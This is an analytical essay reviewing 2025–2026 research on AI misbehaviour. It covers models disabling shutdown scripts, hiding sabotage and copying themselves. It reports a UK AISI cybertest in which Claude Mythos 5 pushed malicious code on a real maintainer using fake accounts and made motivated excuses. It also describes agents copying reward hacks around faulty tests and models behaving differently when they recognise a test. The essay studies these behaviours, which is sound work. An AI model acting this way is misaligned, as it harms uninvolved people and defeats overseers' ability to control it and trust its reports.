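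Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 hid its interference, and it did so once. Many of them interfered openly, which still means refusing human control but lets people respond. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures. They refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model might misbehave in a version they never tried. The samples are also small, so a model that hid nothing in 20 runs could still hide its interference up to about 16 per cent of the time, at 95 per cent confidence.

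In 2025 Lynch and colleagues knew of no such behaviour outside experiments. They now cite a real case as a warning sign. After a volunteer who maintains a software library rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent published an article attacking him to make him change his mind.

### Shutdown tests and instrumental goals

Palisade Research tested whether models resist being switched off. Its researchers gave models a series of simple problems and, as Thorstad describes, told the model partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. In more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, several models sometimes disabled the script. In the worst case, a model did so 97 per cent of the time even when explicitly told not to interfere.

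One interpretation is that the models had a motive to resist shutdown, like Russell's coffee robot, because they could not solve any more problems once shut down. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and that it was unclear which took priority. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting once the researchers made the priority clear.

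The reply explains Gemini's behaviour well, but it is harder to apply to a model that interferes 97 per cent of the time after being told not to. Perhaps reinforcement learning on such problems had trained that model to prioritise finishing so strongly that it gave little weight to other instructions. This would be a fault of motive, though not a wish to survive. Thorstad adds that most of the results for the other 12 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. He accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but says it would take a further argument to show that future systems will do so when the result would be a catastrophe.

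In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues looked for a wider range of instrumental goals. They suspected that reinforcement learning on hard problems makes models more likely to pursue such goals than training on human ratings does. They wrote test scenarios and compared models trained each way, such as OpenAI's o1 and earlier chat models. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself.

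Omohundro would have predicted this copying, since two copies can earn more than one. But models that differ in their training usually also differ in size, data and skill, so comparing them cannot easily isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A test scenario about making money without limits may also suggest to the model that extreme measures are welcome.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* used the same scenarios to test how much the wording of the request mattered. One model pursued instrumental goals in about 82 per cent of cases when a short addition to the request encouraged them, and in about 3 per cent when the addition discouraged them. The model evidently gave great weight to what its instructions permitted, whereas a machine that cared only about money would ignore a request not to copy itself unless ignoring it would lose money.

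### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, an AI model took actions that affected real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute was measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks, using exercises in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given the models internet access, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times and found 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond what the exercises allowed, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in 9 of the model's 43 runs.

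In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods and failed. It then submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and used fake accounts to press him to accept it. He did not accept the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

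If Mythos 5 sincerely believed this, the attack resulted from a factual mistake and isn't evidence of a bad motive. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the situation in a simulation. During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it questions about the maintainer and the rules.

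After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking just as often. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Correcting the model's factual mistake changed its answers but not its behaviour, so a simple mistake can't explain the attacks. An explicit prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, which shows that the model was able to change course, but evidence that the attack would hurt a stranger did not stop it in any run. A more mundane explanation for this difference is that a plain order not to attack stands out more in a long technical summary than scattered facts about the maintainer do.

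The replays have other weaknesses. A model may give less weight to a summary than to what it has seen directly, and Mythos 5 sometimes noticed contradictions in the edited summary. Everything in the replays was also simulated. But if Mythos 5 had recognized this, we would expect it to say so when asked directly, and instead it increasingly said that the maintainer was real.

### Moral knowledge without the matching behaviour

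Mythos 5 could reach the right answer about the attack and still carry it out. Dung described this combination when he distinguished moral ability from moral goals. It weakens the hope, encouraged by Müller and Cannon's argument, that a system able to think about right and wrong would act on its conclusions. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident with seven models, and all except Claude Opus 5.5 frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

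A model that knows an attack is harmful but decides that finishing the task matters more is different from one that never considers the harm. Järviniemi and colleagues read the private reasoning that models write before acting. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with attacks, depending on the model. So in many runs the model may have had the relevant knowledge without using it, just as a driver who knows that texting at the wheel is dangerous may answer a message without thinking about the danger.

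Mythos 5 might stop if it were reminded of what it knew at the right moment. To test this, researchers could ask it about the maintainer in the middle of the task, leave its answer in the transcript, and let it continue. If it stopped, the problem would mainly be that it had not been attending to what it knew. If it said that the attack would hurt a real person and then attacked anyway, we would have much better evidence that it gave the harm too little weight.

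Mythos 5 also used bad arguments to excuse its behavior. For example, it argued that the maintainer must be an AI because his project contained instructions for AI coding assistants, though plenty of human programmers use those. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they tested. All of these arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such errors, so a general lack of reasoning ability probably isn't the cause.

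Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. A machine that cared only about its task would not need to convince itself that its victim was not real. So the excuses may mean that Mythos 5 cared somewhat about harming real people, but not enough to judge the evidence fairly. Or the model may have picked up the human habit of making excuses from its training text, as Amodei's account of humanlike motives would suggest, but not the guilt that usually prompts them.

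### Cheating that spreads between agents

Mythos 5 behaved differently when working than when answering questions, though its abilities were the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, produced an even larger change by altering what models knew about their teammates. His 17 experiments used 20,111 AI agents, each a copy of an existing model that he did not retrain.

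The agents had to solve programming problems, each of which came with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report that the test was faulty. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. When agents running one of OpenAI's models worked alone, 7 per cent cheated this way. Other agents worked in teams and could see what their teammates had submitted. Among those that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheating code, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

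Seeing the cheat may have shown the agents a way past the test that they would not have found themselves. That would be a small but relevant gain in capability, even though it did not make them better programmers. Vaid therefore also considers the explanation that the accepted cheat gave them permission to cheat, and several of his comparisons help to separate the two explanations.

When single agents saw a working cheat but not where it came from, the number who cheated rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. When they saw no cheat and were told only that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when they saw an empty team record and no such sentence. So permission seems to have increased cheating more than seeing a method did. The 30 cases also mean that many of the agents already knew how to cheat.

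Other results make it harder to choose between the two explanations. Cheating fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. This supports the permission explanation, but 68 per cent is still far above 7 per cent. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated. Telling single agents that the working cheat came from a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference. Probably both explanations are partly right, and agents are most likely to cheat when they have both a method and a reason to think it will be accepted.

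All of this could happen without any change in the agents' goals. Like the chess robot deciding whether to rent a computer, an agent can choose differently because its beliefs have changed. Here, the belief is about whether the system will accept a cheat.

The effect was also fairly short-lived. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with no record of teammates' work, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39 per cent cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which 44 per cent of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When these networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. If cheating had become a goal, we would expect at least some agents to continue.

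Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. Being able to follow a bad example evidently does not make a model tend to follow it, but the tendency may depend on the setting. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Wrong goals or incoherence?

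A model that misbehaves may be consistently pursuing a goal its designers did not intend, or it may be erratic. In one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-5.5 works for the founder of a failed company who is misleading his investors about money he has paid himself. In one run, the model helped him and removed the payment from a file. In another, it refused to send the misleading notice. In a third, it first helped him, then passed information to a lawyer and warned the investors after he told it to stop. It is hard to name one goal that would explain all three runs.

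Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its errors into a consistent part, called bias, and an inconsistent part, called variance:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Suppose two AIs are each supposed to pay a £100 invoice. The first always pays £110, so its average squared error is 10² = 100. All of that error is bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second pays £90 half the time and £110 the other half. Its average squared error is also 100, but its average payment is correct, so all of the error is variance and its incoherence is 1. We might suspect the first AI of favouring the supplier, but not the second.

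Hägele and colleagues gave models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, collecting at least 30 answers to most questions. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different answer nearly every time, whereas one would expect a model with a firm wish to survive to answer more consistently.

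In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors of every kind. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

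These results help correct the assumption that a more capable system must also be more single-minded. But most of the errors the researchers measured were wrong answers or faulty code, which need not have anything to do with goals. For example, a model that always gives the same wrong answer in chemistry has learned something false and is not trying to mislead anyone.

The measure can also miss the failures that matter most. Suppose that a model should never attack anyone but does so in a share *p* of its runs. If we count an attack as 1 and no attack as 0, its average squared error is *p*, its squared bias is *p*², and its variance is *p* − *p*². Its incoherence is therefore

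$$\frac{p - p^2}{p} = 1 - p$$

A model that attacks once in 100 runs has an incoherence of 0.99, even if that attack is sustained and every step serves the same end. In the July incident, Mythos 5 kept working towards one result despite a long series of setbacks, but it took unsanctioned actions in only 9 of 43 runs. A system that is inconsistent across runs can still be consistent within one, and a single consistent run may be enough to do serious harm.

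In the replays, however, Mythos 5 attacked whenever it had no explicit order to stop, so its incoherence by this formula was 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 0.05 in the sabotage scenario. Both models are far more capable than those Hägele and colleagues tested, and both made long series of decisions, so they are counterexamples to the idea that such failures will nearly always be erratic. But researchers picked these cases because the behaviour was striking, so we can't infer from them what is typical.

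### Does unwanted behaviour increase with capability?

The second part of the UK investigation provides the best figures for comparing models of different ability. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also recorded the main reason each model gave in its reasoning for not going through with an attack. The table lists each company's models roughly from oldest to newest.

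| Company | Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not allowed, or harmful |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not allowed, or harmful |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% | Not allowed, or harmful |
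| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Not allowed, or harmful |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not allowed, or harmful |

OpenAI's models attacked more often as they became more capable. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported this in September. The attack rate for Anthropic's models rose steeply and then fell almost to zero, though their ability to carry out cyberattacks did not fall. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model equals or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's internal cybersecurity tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that Opus 5.5 likewise equals or exceeds Mythos 5.1.

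A model's rate of attacks can rise without the model becoming more willing to attack. Suppose a model is willing to attack in half the exercises but finds a way in only a tenth of those, so it attacks in 5 per cent of exercises. If a later version is equally willing but finds a way six times out of ten, it attacks in 30 per cent. Its propensity, meaning how often it does something it is able to do, has not changed. This may explain part of OpenAI's increase, since GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for not attacking. It would also fit Bostrom's warning that a system may behave well only until it becomes able to gain by behaving badly.

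GPT-6 Astra may also have attacked at such a high rate because it thought that nothing it did was real. In 89 per cent of its runs, its reasoning included a statement that the results it was getting were made up. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the attacks were still against its instructions.

Lower ability cannot explain the fall among Anthropic's models, because Mythos 5.1 is at least as good at attacking as Mythos 5. Either the newer models had become less willing to attack, or they behaved well because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while the institute says it can't rule out that the models were cautious because they knew they were being watched. The newer Anthropic models considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos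 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of its runs.

Mythos 5 attacked in 60 per cent of the UK exercises, and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. If test awareness explained the whole drop, Mythos 5.1 would have to have recognised 99.5 per cent of the exercises in which it would otherwise have attacked, and held back every time. That seems a very high rate, even if the model can recognise a test without saying so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own audits, which look at a model's internal activity as well as its words, test awareness shaped a significant choice in 35 per cent of Mythos 5.1's transcripts and 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's. The UK exercises may be easier to recognise than those audits, but it seems more likely that better training explains at least some of the improvement.

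Other experiments show no steady trend either. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 interfered without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. In Vaid's experiments, a single accepted cheat raised the rate to 86 per cent for the much older GPT-4.1 and to 96 and 58 per cent for two versions of GPT-5.6. If capability largely determined these tendencies, models of similar ability should behave more alike, and rates should not rise and fall across successive versions from one company.

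A model's general record can also be a poor guide to what it will do in a particular setting. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its behaviour in tests to be roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In the UK exercises, Mythos 5 attacked in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 8 per cent for Opus 4.8. The true difference may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 often had not finished when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

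These rates come from situations that researchers designed to tempt a model, so they are weak evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search found four, not counting the incident in the UK test, but in most of the transcripts the model presumably had no opportunity to gain such access.

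It is also an exaggeration to call most of this behaviour power-seeking. Mythos 5 sought access to a computer system, which is power in the sense that it gives more options, but apparently only to finish an exercise. The models that disabled a shutdown script or sabotaged a research project came closer to what people fear because they overrode human control, but they did so over one task and did not try to keep control afterwards. None of these experiments offered a model lasting power that was useless for its task, so they cannot show whether any current model would seek it.
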